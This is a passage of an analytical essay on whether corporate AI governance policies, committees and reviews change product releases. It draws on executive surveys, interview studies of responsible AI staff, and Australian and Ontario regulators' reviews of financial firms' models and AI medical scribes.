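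The extra spending on strategy is also ambiguous. Managers who took the risks more seriously might spend $30,000 working out which products need careful testing, or they might spend it on policies that would look good in court, as Edelman's account of symbolic compliance would predict. Both would appear in the budget as "strategy", but the cut in training is a discouraging sign.

All these answers were intentions that managers stated shortly after reading the text, and such intentions may not lead to action. In a newer experiment, researchers gave German tax advisers information about how far AI could automate their work, then compared their answers with their later job advertisements. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports that the information raised the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points, but that the changes in beliefs and plans led to no observable change in the vacancies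 that firms posted between April and August 2025. Hiring is a different decision from buying software, and a few months may be too short to see a change in either. The researchers could check for action only because they had linked the survey to outside records. An experiment on AI policies could similarly compare what managers promise to test with the test plans that their teams later file.

### What longer-studied fields add

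Research on business codes began decades before companies wrote AI policies, and its results are mixed. In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 empirical studies. About 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak relationship, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed results. Kaptein and Schwartz attributed much of the disagreement to differences in how the studies defined a code and how they defined and measured success. The tally also gives a small classroom exercise the same weight as a study of a large workforce, so the 35% figure is not the probability that a given code will work.

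The studies that McNamara and colleagues cite are similarly divided. Several experiments with simulated decisions found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, while others found no significant effect. One study of computer abuse, such as sabotaging a competitor's security, found that codes had little influence on information systems employees and that their tendency to deny responsibility for the consequences of their actions had more influence.

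Business codes are only loosely comparable to AI policies because they deal largely with conduct that employees can recognise as wrong, such as taking bribes or falsifying accounts. A code can remind employees of the rule or make punishment more likely. But an honest product team could still fail to think of testing how the chatbot responds to a customer who writes "cant pay n my mums on oxygen". Evidence on codes of conduct may therefore be a fair guide to whether a policy will stop people from knowingly skipping a test, but not to whether it will help them design one.

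Diversity policies offer a closer parallel, since companies adopted them under similar legal and public pressure and often created committees to oversee them. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied data from 1971 to 2002 on 708 private US workplaces. Employers had to report the sex and race of their staff to the government, so the researchers could see whether the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management changed after a workplace adopted a particular diversity measure.

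Diversity training and evaluating managers on diversity did the least to increase those shares. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest increases followed measures that made someone responsible for progress, such as a written plan with goals, a committee or a dedicated member of staff. Training and mentoring also worked better in workplaces that had assigned responsibility.

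By analogy, the electricity supplier might achieve more by making a named manager responsible for the hand-over rate than by sending the product team on an ethics course. The finding also counts against the idea that committees never have any effect. But workplaces chose their own measures, and those that appointed a diversity manager may already have been more determined to change. Being responsible for a result is also different from having the authority to make a decision. Someone who misses a recruitment target this year can try again next year, whereas an AI launch may happen only once, on a fixed date.

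The main obstacle to repeating the study for AI is the lack of comparable records. Kalev and colleagues had three decades of government filings that used the same categories for every employer. No such series exists for companies' tests of their AI systems, so most of what is known about large numbers of companies comes from their own statements.

### How many companies have a policy, and what it covers

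The AI Company Data Initiative, run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, collects what companies disclose about their use of AI. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) reports its results for 1,000 companies in 13 sectors. Nearly half of the companies (48%) disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines. Among the companies with a strategy, 76% reported oversight by management, but only 41%, or about a fifth of the full sample, made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them.

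Fowler, a director at the foundation, describes this as governance on paper and not in practice. This is a weakness, since product teams can hardly follow a policy they have never seen. But disclosures don't reliably show how companies behave. A company could circulate its policy internally without saying so publicly, and would then look worse than it is. Another could require all employees to confirm that they have read the policy, then launch its products exactly as before.

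*The AI Governance Gap*, a May 2026 report from the American Arbitration Association's research arm, the AAA-ICDR Institute, draws on a survey of 500 senior legal and executive leaders at organisations with annual revenues of at least $100 million. Although 87% of the organisations had formal AI governance principles or policies, only 22% of respondents thought these worked effectively in practice. Another 56% described good structures with inconsistent execution, and 20% saw a significant gap between policy and practice.

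The same survey asked organisations at which stages they apply their governance. It found that 72% did so in development and testing, but 37% at "deployment readiness", 44% in monitoring after launch and 4% at retirement. Taken literally, these figures mean that nearly two-thirds of organisations have no governance at the stage where a release gate would be. But the labels may exaggerate the drop. The supplier's hand-over test helps decide before launch whether the chatbot is ready, yet a respondent would probably count it under development and testing.

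Only 33% of organisations had a clear escalation process with defined ways to resolve a problem when an AI system misbehaves, while 42% dealt with incidents informally, case by case. Among organisations that used AI extensively, 63% had a clear process, compared with 3% of those with limited use. Extensive users may have learned from experience to prepare, while some limited users may have had too few incidents to need a procedure. An organisation could also be good at escalating faults in a running system but have no way for an engineer to escalate an objection to a launch.

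The institute also concludes that weak governance is not a problem of resources, because only 6% of respondents chose adequate resources as the main difference between effective and ineffective governance, while 68% chose strong collaboration between legal, technical and business teams. This is some evidence that a lack of resources is not the main reason for poor testing. But the respondents were general counsel, technology leaders and other executives, many of whom help set the budgets. Someone who has to review 300 products a year might rank the causes differently. Understaffing can also cause poor collaboration, for example if a company has one lawyer for twenty product teams.

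### Authority and bypassed reviews

The accounting and consulting firm EY commissioned an online poll of 500 leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees in early 2026. According to EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), 50% said their AI governance or ethics leaders had full independent authority to halt important or profitable projects that failed the company's safety and ethical standards. Another 42% said stopping such a project required the board or chief executive to step in or approve.

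If the first figure is right, decision rights are much more common than the descriptions of advisory committees suggest. Yet the respondents also reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight. Both figures can be right, because even an ethics leader with an absolute veto can't block a project they don't know about. A company can also easily grant a veto on paper if it has never had to give anything up because of it. It would have been more useful to ask when the ethics leader last halted a profitable project and whether the decision stood.

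A second survey, which EY (2026) published in September, covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion (Neely, 2026). Although 98% had a formal AI governance policy, 47% acknowledged that their organisation had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. Gonzalez (2026) describes the 47% as the share of AI decision-makers who know that their organisation has bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster.

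This is direct testimony that large companies break their own rules to launch on time, and the respondents had little reason to invent it. It does not show how often this happens. Suppose two companies each release 100 AI products in a year. One skips a single review, for a tool that summarises meetings, and the other skips 60, including reviews of products that affect people's jobs. An honest respondent at either company would answer yes. With 202 respondents, the sampling error alone is about seven percentage points in either direction, even if EY chose them at random. The true share could also be higher, because executives may not hear about every skipped review.

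The finding fits the argument that the business unit gains from speed while others bear much of the risk. But both accounts of the survey question suggest that it named the deadline as the reason for bypassing review. If so, the finding doesn't measure how often companies bypass reviews for other reasons, such as a backlog or a form that makes no sense for the product.

### What the wording leaves out

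Other surveys include employees' misuse of AI tools, which is a different problem from a failure of release review. KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026), a syndicated article on a Californian television station's website, contrasts that figure with the 91% of executives whose organisations have such policies. Working around a policy could mean pasting a customer's letter into an unapproved chatbot or launching a product without its safety test. The first is misuse of a tool by staff and calls for training or a better approved tool. Only the second is a failure of release review, and the headline figure doesn't show how common it is. EY's poll of technology companies also mixes the two problems. Its finding that 45% had a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data concerns employees' use of unauthorised AI tools, so it is not evidence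 about how those companies test their own products.

The answers a poll offers can also produce a striking result. In the same poll, 85% of executives said their organisation put speed to market first and managed ethical and regulatory risks as the technology developed. The other 15% chose the alternative, which was to prioritise "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". A company that tests its products carefully for a month and then releases them in stages fits neither description well, but its executives might easily choose the first and be counted in the headline figure as preferring speed to vetting.

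Reported levels of confidence in AI governance depend on how survey answers are grouped. Grant Thornton, another accounting and consulting firm, found in early 2026 that 78% of nearly 1,000 US business leaders lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. That figure would include leaders who were fairly sure of passing. In the AAA-ICDR Institute's survey, 22% of respondents were very confident and 72% somewhat confident that their organisations could produce enough evidence of their governance decisions for regulators, auditors or courts. One could therefore report either that 78% were less than very confident or that 94% were at least somewhat confident.

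Surveys published by vendors tend to identify a problem the vendor can help solve. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* draws on 200 technical leaders and practitioners and calls governance the biggest barrier to spreading AI through an organisation. It lists manual reviews and central approval boards among the governance models that can't keep up. Zapier sells workflow software and chose not to have an AI ethics committee. Its respondents may well be right about slow reviews, but a firm that sold ethics consulting would probably have asked different questions.

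EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* cites a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software. In the survey, 96% of respondents said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. This does not prove that policies affect releases, because a respondent could have answered yes over a single tedious form, and a delay does not show that anyone ran a better test.

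Comparing companies within a survey also makes it hard to tell whether governance caused the better results. For *companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes*, EY surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries in August and September 2025. Executives whose companies monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improvements in revenue growth. Monitoring may have helped, perhaps by catching faults early, but it is just as plausible that well-run companies both monitor their systems and grow faster, or that growing companies can afford the monitoring. The same executives described both the controls and the results, so optimistic respondents could also have produced part of the link by rating both highly.

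More encouragingly, the September survey reported that 92% of companies that put their AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and Neely says these reviews changed deployment decisions. EY sells assurance services, so it has an interest in this finding, and companies may reserve such reviews for products that already worry them. Still, a changed decision is much closer to the purpose of a review than a policy or a completed form is.

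## What staff and researchers report from inside companies

Researchers have mostly relied on interviews with staff to find out who raised a problem, who heard about it and why the launch went ahead. A survey can establish that almost half of a group of executives knew of a bypassed review, but it can't provide these details. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a poor guide to how often concerns get lost.

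### Launches, numbers and reorganisations

The earlier studies describe responsible AI staff who had to rely on persuasion. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. Interviewees said product teams were friendly until a recommendation might delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time and resources, and company leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when a major change would mean redoing much of the work. Interviewees who had joined a project at the idea stage reported better results.

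Harms were also hard to express in the metrics companies used to judge their teams, such as revenue or monthly users. One intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a product alone would be worse than slowing it down, and never saw evidence that strong. The comparison was uneven because a company can measure a fall in engagement within days, while the damage may appear years later and somewhere else. When ethics staff gave engineers software for measuring fairness, the engineers reasonably asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and often nobody could say.

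The ethics staff had little formal authority, so their influence depended on knowing whom to talk to. Frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships. One intern, for example, had three bosses in three months.

Employees who objected bore much of the risk themselves. One interviewee, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, started a company's AI ethics work but left it for fear of having to expose a problem around launch time with no protection. Many interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised groups faced even greater risk.

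Relying on goodwill also affected which products received attention. Ethics staff worked closely with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that did not, so review could be most thorough where it was least needed. A director outside the ethics staff told the researchers that ethical problems rarely surfaced and that there had never been a need to consult the company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

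### Arguments that move a product team

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Some of these companies had made ethics review compulsory before release, alongside privacy and security reviews. Product teams there had to submit risk assessments and test results. Senior leaders sometimes questioned data that looked cherry-picked, and reviewers could require essential changes before release.

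A formal process gave the staff more influence, but it did not guarantee that they would win a disagreement. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined release procedures recalled being told that one major product would launch in three months: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

Interviewees had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem barely disrupts a product team's work, while fixing it may mean removing a feature or delaying a launch. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs, but the product team considered that feature a selling point. It kept the feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere, so the review changed the product only where the product team agreed.

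Legal requirements were the most effective argument. One interviewee said a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of executive displeasure. Staff also presented harms as product faults, some to avoid an argument about ethics and others because they saw the harms that way. During a scandal or an election, product teams accepted changes they would normally resist, and some of that work continued afterwards.

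Concerns that fitted none of these arguments rarely made progress. A product manager working on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to proceed if there was no legal risk and a high cost to the product. The title *Minimum Viable Ethics* refers to this narrow range and is modelled on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release.

This is a bad sign for the electricity supplier's hand-over test. Only a small minority of customers depend on medical equipment, so the number of users affected would do little to justify the test. It would probably go ahead if a lawyer said that consumer protection rules required it, but the decision would then depend more on the wording of the law than on how badly a customer could be hurt.

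Several of the staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that their job was to supply accurate information and that product teams should make the final decision. Such staff might be reluctant to use a veto even if their company gave them one.

### What has changed since

Practice has changed since those interviews. According to Deng and colleagues, studies published up to 2022 often found that developers tested for unfair results only when an individual pressed for it or after a public embarrassment. More recent studies describe regular testing, specialised jobs, oversight boards with members from several departments, and risk thresholds that a tool must meet before deployment. Some employees' performance targets now include documenting model evaluations.

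The comparison is rough because the earlier and later studies sampled different people. Vaast, however, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and heard that people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This greater awareness is not evidence that anyone delayed a product.

More than 120 of the 161 papers, both early and recent, mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. A similar number found that the people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise for it. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, some companies formally required fairness testing without providing anyone qualified to do it. A 2023 study found practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to defend the model. This would comply with a rule that requires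 fairness testing before release.

### Product managers look upwards

Responsible AI staff tend to describe product managers as the people who decide, but product managers disagree. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US product managers about generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, about half of them product managers. They concluded that product managers see themselves more as "guardrails", who uphold standards that senior managers set, than as gatekeepers, who decide what may be released. Some interviewees, usually at larger companies, assumed another team was handling ethics. One trusted that colleagues had already approved the tool as responsible. Another said promotions depended on shipping products.

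If both groups describe their companies accurately, a decision can end up with no one responsible for it. The supplier's review committee might assume that the product manager has arranged a hand-over test, while the product manager assumes that the committee would have asked for one. Both could be sincere, and neither would think they had decided to skip the test.

The survey suggests that individuals mostly do what they can do alone. About 47% of respondents had taken steps to protect data privacy, but only 25% had audited a generative AI tool and 14% had done adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Respondents with clear incentives at work were more likely to have done audits and adversarial testing, but incentives had no statistically significant link with privacy precautions. This fits the economic argument that people need a reason to do work that takes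 their unit's time and money.

Smith and colleagues also report that favourable conditions made some practices up to fourteen times more likely. That figure is an odds ratio of 14.4 for adversarial testing at organisations with a policy on generative AI, and it overstates the difference in likelihood. If 5% of people at organisations without a policy did such testing, the ratio would imply about 43% at organisations with one, which is between eight and nine times as high. The link does not show that policies cause testing, since an organisation that values testing may well write a policy too. Google funded the research, and a large technology company helped to recruit the interviewees.

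### Bringing a rule to the team

A few researchers have watched a company try to put rules into practice. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied a European startup with about ten people in development and related jobs. The startup already had a certificate for its AI management system, but the certificate covers the organisation's processes, while the EU AI Act sets duties for each AI system. Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, turned parts of the Act into 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight developers and product staff spent 90 minutes working out how to meet them.

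The team readily accepted requirements that helped its own work. The act requires automatic logs, and the developers already wanted to trace faults that customers reported, so they installed one system for both purposes. To meet other requirements, the team had to do little more than document what it already did. For example, the product already made it clear to users that they were dealing with AI.

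The developers were much less interested in technical documentation and formal risk management, which they thought mainly served auditors. They rated both as a lot of effort for little benefit. This is a problem for a review committee, which depends on such records. Without a risk register, the committee may never learn that a bug could leave an ill customer without help, even if the developer is right that the register won't help fix the bug.

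Staff turned the results into tasks in the company's ordinary project software, and management agreed on a 12-month plan. Two participants wrote afterwards that they had come to think regulation could lead to improvements. But seven of the eight agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources. The startup's products were not in the act's high-risk category, so the workshop did not show what happens when a requirement would delay or prevent a launch.

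In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for twelve months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit, a structured check of whether an organisation's conduct matches its stated principles. Earlier research on such audits had concentrated on how to measure and display a system's properties, but AstraZeneca's main difficulties were common in large organisations. It had to keep standards consistent across decentralised units, decide what the audit covered, get staff to change how they worked, and measure the results.

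Decentralisation matters because divisions can define AI differently. If one division counts every statistical forecast as AI and another counts only systems that learn from data, the audit would cover the same sales forecast in one division but not the other, and both could say that they followed the company's principles. Head office could impose a single definition, but it would need to know what tools each division uses, and in a decentralised company it may not. Because AstraZeneca also had difficulty measuring results, the case provides better evidence of what an audit requires than of whether it changes a product.

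### The path of one concern

None of these studies follows a single concern from its discovery to a launch, but their findings can be combined. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) offers a useful outline for doing this, drawing on interviews with 14 people in law enforcement, charities, companies and research who design, use or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. People might fail to recognise a problem, or recognise it but prioritise something else. They might lack the means to act, or leave the matter to somebody else. Even when they acted, the system might incorporate only part of their concern, or the change might not last.

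Suppose a tester at an electricity supplier is reading chatbot transcripts and finds a customer who wrote "cant pay n my mums on oxygen". The chatbot replied with a link to the tariff page.

The tester first has to recognize that the message shows more than a spelling problem. When Do-Ngoc and Carmel asked a participant in data-driven investigations whether demographic indicators could contribute to racial profiling, the participant had nothing to add. The question did not fit how that person had learned to think about the data. A tester who has never dealt with customers in debt might likewise record the message as a typing error and take the concern no further.

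A tester who sees the danger has to decide whether to report it. The University of Manchester's announcement *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research, but does not give the number interviewed. The engineers readily identified risks and could name safeguards they wanted, but many felt unable to put those safeguards into practice. The lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, said that raising concerns hurt people professionally. The tester at the supplier might therefore mention the message to a friend over lunch but not report it.

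If the tester reports the message, the product manager will ask how common the problem is. The team runs a hand-over test and gets 96% against a target of 99%. The concern is now "hand-overs three points below target", which is more precise and more likely to get attention, but no longer mentions anyone on oxygen. Staff in the earlier studies deliberately turned concerns into numbers like this to get a hearing. The numbers can also be difficult to get. One ethics worker interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues could not test products through the connection that real users had, and had to write programs to collect the outputs.

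The product manager then weighs the three points against a winter launch. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they often agreed to spread fixes over several releases, and that product teams preferred quick patches. Here the patch might be to add "oxygen" to the words that trigger a hand-over, which would catch the original message but miss "dads dialisis machine". The full fix is put off until spring, and the person who promised it may have been moved in a reorganisation by then.

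Finally, the customer-service director receives a one-page summary that reads "Hand-overs: known issue, mitigation in place" and approves the launch. The review committee receives the same page, if it receives anything. Every word of the summary is true, but to reopen the matter, the tester would have to tell a director that it is misleading, a few days before a launch that the whole department has been working towards.

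Concerns can be lost or altered on this path even if everyone acts in good faith. If, for illustration, a concern had an 80% chance of getting through each of the five stages intact, and the stages were independent, only about 33% of concerns would reach the director in their original form. Making one stage perfect, for instance by training testers to recognise every problem, would raise that to 41%. This may be why companies can spend heavily on ethics training and see little difference in what they release.

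Ethical concerns do sometimes change a design. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe a research team that was building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation. The team considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names, and frontline practitioners supported the idea, but the team left photographs out because it decided they could put workers at too much risk. It had time for fieldwork because it was based in a research institute, and it met the people who would use the tool. A charity designed a support chatbot on the assumption that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has a quick-exit button, requires no account and resets after two hours of inactivity.

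### Whether there is a gap at all

Some researchers reject the idea of a gap between principles and practice. Ruster and Davis made this argument in *The Gaps that Never Were* (2025), after fieldwork with three AI startups. They describe principles and practices as "integrated, nonlinear, and dynamically evolving" (quoted in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos). On this view, engineers work out what a principle such as fairness requires as they choose data, deal with users and argue about particular cases, rather than receiving it as a finished instruction to obey or ignore.

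Do-Ngoc and Carmel add that many ethical decisions look purely technical. When a developer chooses which records to use as a proxy for "exploitation", for example, that choice also determines whom the system flags as suspicious. Their interviewees were committed to the same cause but disagreed about what it required. The charity behind the support chatbot avoided collecting personal data because it could expose a victim, while an interviewee who worked in dark-web intelligence wanted as much data as possible because it could help find one.

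An investigator who only read the policy and then checked the release would miss the point at which somebody at the supplier defined a "successful hand-over" or decided which test messages to leave out. Good decisions can be just as hard to find, because a decision not to collect a photograph leaves no trace in the finished tool. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore want developers to record which alternatives they rejected and why. The startup's developers were already meeting some legal requirements without knowing it, which is another reason not to judge practice by paperwork alone.

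If staff disagree about what fairness requires, they need a way to settle the disagreement, preferably with the people the system will affect. Ordering them to comply with the fairness principle will not help.

But the objection is much weaker where a rule is specific. If a policy requires a score of 99% before launch and the supplier launches at 96%, there is a gap between policy and practice, even if everyone acted thoughtfully. Many of the staff in the earlier studies also knew what they wanted changed, but a product team had turned them down. Do-Ngoc and Carmel deliberately chose a field in which people share a strong social purpose, so their findings cannot rule out commercial pressure as the main explanation in an ordinary software company. Their account of how concerns weaken or disappear still compares what people thought was right with what they built. It describes several smaller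 gaps instead of one large one, which is more useful to anyone trying to close them.

### Who the researchers spoke to

Most of these samples are small and largely self-selected. Researchers found participants through LinkedIn, personal contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The resulting bias could make the accounts too favorable or too critical of companies. People with the most damaging stories may have been the least free to tell them, while those who had lost their jobs or left in frustration may have been more eager to talk than satisfied colleagues.

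The studies agree partly because they are related. Ali, Ahlawat and Smith and their colleagues all used the theory of decoupling to analyse their interviews, and the later two studies build on the first. Researchers who expect a separation between policy and practice may notice it more readily. The agreement between people in different jobs is more persuasive. Ethics staff, product managers and engineers all report pressure to release quickly, even though product managers have little reason to make excuses for ethics staff.

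Several of the researchers have ties to the industry. Five of the nine people who wrote the 2026 review work at Microsoft Research, and one of the four who wrote *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* worked at Google. Such ties can give researchers access that outsiders lack, but they may also affect which companies researchers study and how bluntly they report. The evidence is also heavily Western. Only nine of the 161 papers in the review included participants from Asia.

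The most serious gap in this research is that it includes few of the executives who approve launches. Most participants advise, build or test, and the director who had never consulted the fairness team was a rare exception. Ethics staff often told Ahlawat and colleagues that they had little insight into how product teams made their final decisions. They can report that they made a recommendation and that the product shipped without it, but they usually cannot say whether the person who approved the launch rejected their advice, misunderstood it or never received it.

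## What regulators and auditors found when they checked

Regulators and public auditors can obtain the paperwork of the people who approved a system, which interviewers mostly could not. A financial regulator can require a firm it licenses to list its AI models and hand over its policies, monitoring records and committee papers. A public auditor can read the bids, score sheets and test results behind a government purchase. Because these documents are dated, a reviewer can often tell whether a test came before or after a launch, and who knew about a fault at the time.

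Reviewers decide how far to look, and checking that a policy exists is much quicker than finding out whether a credit model refused the wrong people. They also tend to use "weak governance" to describe both firms that have no rule about testing and firms that have one but ignore it. Ignoring a rule may be an example of decoupling, in which practice departs from written policy, but a firm with no rule has nothing to depart from.

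### Twenty-three financial firms

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates how financial firms treat their customers. ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) covers 624 uses of AI that directly or indirectly affected consumers, at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms as of December 2023. ASIC read the firms' policies and other documents and met 12 of the firms in June 2024. It chose firms it thought were likely to use AI, so its figures don't describe the whole industry.

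About half of the firms had updated their risk policies or procedures for AI. Most of the others relied on existing documents, such as codes of conduct and IT policies, and ASIC could not always tell whether this was a deliberate choice or they had never considered the matter. Only 12 firms had AI policies, guidance or checklists that mentioned fairness or a related idea such as discrimination, and only 10 had anything in writing about telling customers that AI was involved. None appeared to have a specific procedure for customers to challenge an AI system's decision or recommendation.

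Twelve firms had included some of Australia's eight voluntary AI ethics principles in their policies and procedures. Some of the wording was so general that ASIC could not see how staff were supposed to apply it. Other firms had no explicit AI principles and cited their codes of conduct instead.

Seven firms had a committee or council to oversee AI, or were setting one up. The better committees included executives from different parts of the firm and had clear authority to make decisions about AI. Others met infrequently and had a poorly defined mandate. ASIC does not say how many committees were in each group, or whether any had ever stopped or changed a model.

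ASIC also compared the maturity of each firm's governance with how much it used AI, expecting the heaviest users to have the most mature governance. Eight firms combined significant use with mature governance, nine had little of either, and four had built up their governance ahead of their use. Only two, both relatively small, used AI significantly with weak governance, so ASIC's warning of a "governance gap" was largely about the future. Fourteen firms planned to use more AI, and 13 of them were improving their governance or planning to, but only one seemed to have improved it first.

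ASIC graded firms as mature partly because they had AI committees, AI policies and regular reports to the board. It did not test how any model affected customers, so the review cannot show that customers of the eight mature firms were better off than customers of the two that lagged. If firms learn that a committee earns them a good grade, they have a reason to form one even if it does nothing, much as Edelman described with employers and judges.

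ASIC had stronger evidence about which harms the firms had considered. In two examples, firms had thought mainly about their own losses. Some noted that a customer could contest a wrong result or that staff could override it, but overlooked customers who give up on an application, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved. Others verified customers' identities with models developed overseas. They had planned for fraudsters getting through, but not for the models wrongly rejecting some groups of Australians more often than others.

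### The credit model nobody could explain

In ASIC's most detailed case, a firm used an AI model to predict whether credit applicants would default. The model's score was only one input, but it could lead the firm to refuse an applicant or offer less credit. The firm reported 10 uses of AI and had not given any of them a risk rating. It produced no policies on how to design, deploy or oversee AI.

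According to an internal report that a senior committee received about ten months after the model went live, the firm had developed the model with "limited understanding" of another company's platform, critical documentation was missing, and governance was poor, with no monitoring process. The model was a "black box" because nobody could explain its variables or how they affected an applicant's score. The firm kept using it for several months, then replaced it with a simpler model whose scores it could explain.

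The committee also read that the model had been "stable", which is weak reassurance because a model that scored applicants from one suburb 40 points too low every month would also be stable.

The firm had no AI policy to break, so this is hard to call decoupling. Structural secrecy might explain the first ten months, but the model stayed in use even after the committee received a report that described the problem bluntly. Competition may be part of the reason. The firm told ASIC that it would be "left behind" without such technology, and it still planned to expand its use of AI.

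But ASIC does not report what the committee decided. The committee may have ordered a replacement the same week and then waited for engineers to build it. In that case, the internal report did change the firm's practice, though slowly. No one outside the firm knows whether the model wrongly refused credit to any applicant.

Two other firms, which ASIC calls Licensee A and Licensee B, used models to predict default and had more ordinary faults. The vendor of the platform on which Licensee A's model was built recalibrated the scores, adjusting how they related to risk. The firm noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and that nobody had documented the effect of the change.

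Such a change can easily affect customers. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 600, and a recalibration lowers every score by 15 points. The lender now refuses applicants who would have scored between 600 and 614, although their finances haven't changed. It could discover this in an afternoon by running past applications through both versions of the model.

Licensee B's model also produced unexpected scores. Staff noticed them during routine weekly monitoring, traced the cause and found that no customers had suffered. ASIC does not mention a review committee at either firm. Licensee B did better because its staff checked the scores regularly and had time to investigate when they seemed wrong.

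Monitoring can serve the firm more than its customers. One firm found that its model underestimated one group's risk, so it adjusted the settings, which raised the prices it offered that group. It kept using the adjusted results while acknowledging that some people in the group might qualify for a lower price under other assessments. ASIC saw no evidence that the firm had considered this in light of its legal duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly.

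At least one firm had not followed its own policy, which required staff to enter every model in a central register. While preparing its answer to ASIC, the firm found models missing from the register and other failures to follow its system. A committee that relied on the register could not have reviewed those models.

ASIC does not name these firms, so outsiders cannot compare its descriptions of them with customers' complaints or the firms' published principles. They also cannot find out whether Licensee A now tests the changes its vendor makes.

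### What the prudential regulator found in 2025

When ASIC collected its figures, generative AI made up only 5% of the AI uses in operation at these firms. In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of the largest ones. APRA (2026) reported in an April letter to the industry that all of them were adopting AI, and that many were already trying it out or introducing it in areas such as loan applications, insurance claims and customer service.

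Most of these firms recognised that existing standards applied to AI, but few had put governance into practice. APRA found weak controls for monitoring models after launch, managing changes to them and retiring them. The volume of software that staff were writing with AI was also straining the firms' controls on changes and releases.

APRA criticised firms for relying on written instructions where they needed enforceable controls. Many had no technical barrier to stop staff from using AI tools outside approved channels, and depended mainly on policy or on detecting misuse afterwards. This finding concerns employees' own use of AI tools, but the same distinction matters for releases. The electricity supplier could write in its policy that no chatbot may launch without a hand-over test, but a director in a hurry could ignore that. It would be much harder to get around software that blocks a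 launch until a test result is on file.

APRA found that many of the risk staff and internal auditors responsible for checking firms' AI under the three lines arrangement lacked the specialist skills or tools to do so. They often checked systems after deployment and tended to examine a sample at a single point in time, which works poorly for models whose behaviour can drift. Many boards were still learning enough about AI to challenge management, and APRA saw too much reliance on vendors' presentations and summaries.

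This evidence for the lack-of-means explanation is stronger than the executives' survey answers against it, because the supervisors had looked at the work itself. But APRA's letter gives no figures for the size of the group or for the shares of it that "few" and "many" describe. APRA and ASIC also looked at different firms and asked different questions, so their reviews cannot show whether governance got better or worse between 2023 and 2025.

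APRA proposed no new requirements, but in its letter it threatened enforcement against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately. *ASIC tightens AI watch, speeds up licensing* (Martin, 2026) reports that ASIC's corporate plan for 2026–27 also includes tougher scrutiny of AI. Neither review measured the effects on customers. ASIC now plans to examine those effects in banking, according to iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*.

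### A test that hardly counted

AI scribes listen to medical appointments and draft the doctor's notes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, drew up a list of approved vendors that doctors and other health professionals can buy them from. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) includes an audit of how the agency chose these vendors.

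Supply Ontario tested the AI scribes by giving every vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments and having medical professionals assess the scribes' notes. The notes from all 20 approved vendors contained mistakes. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one appointment.

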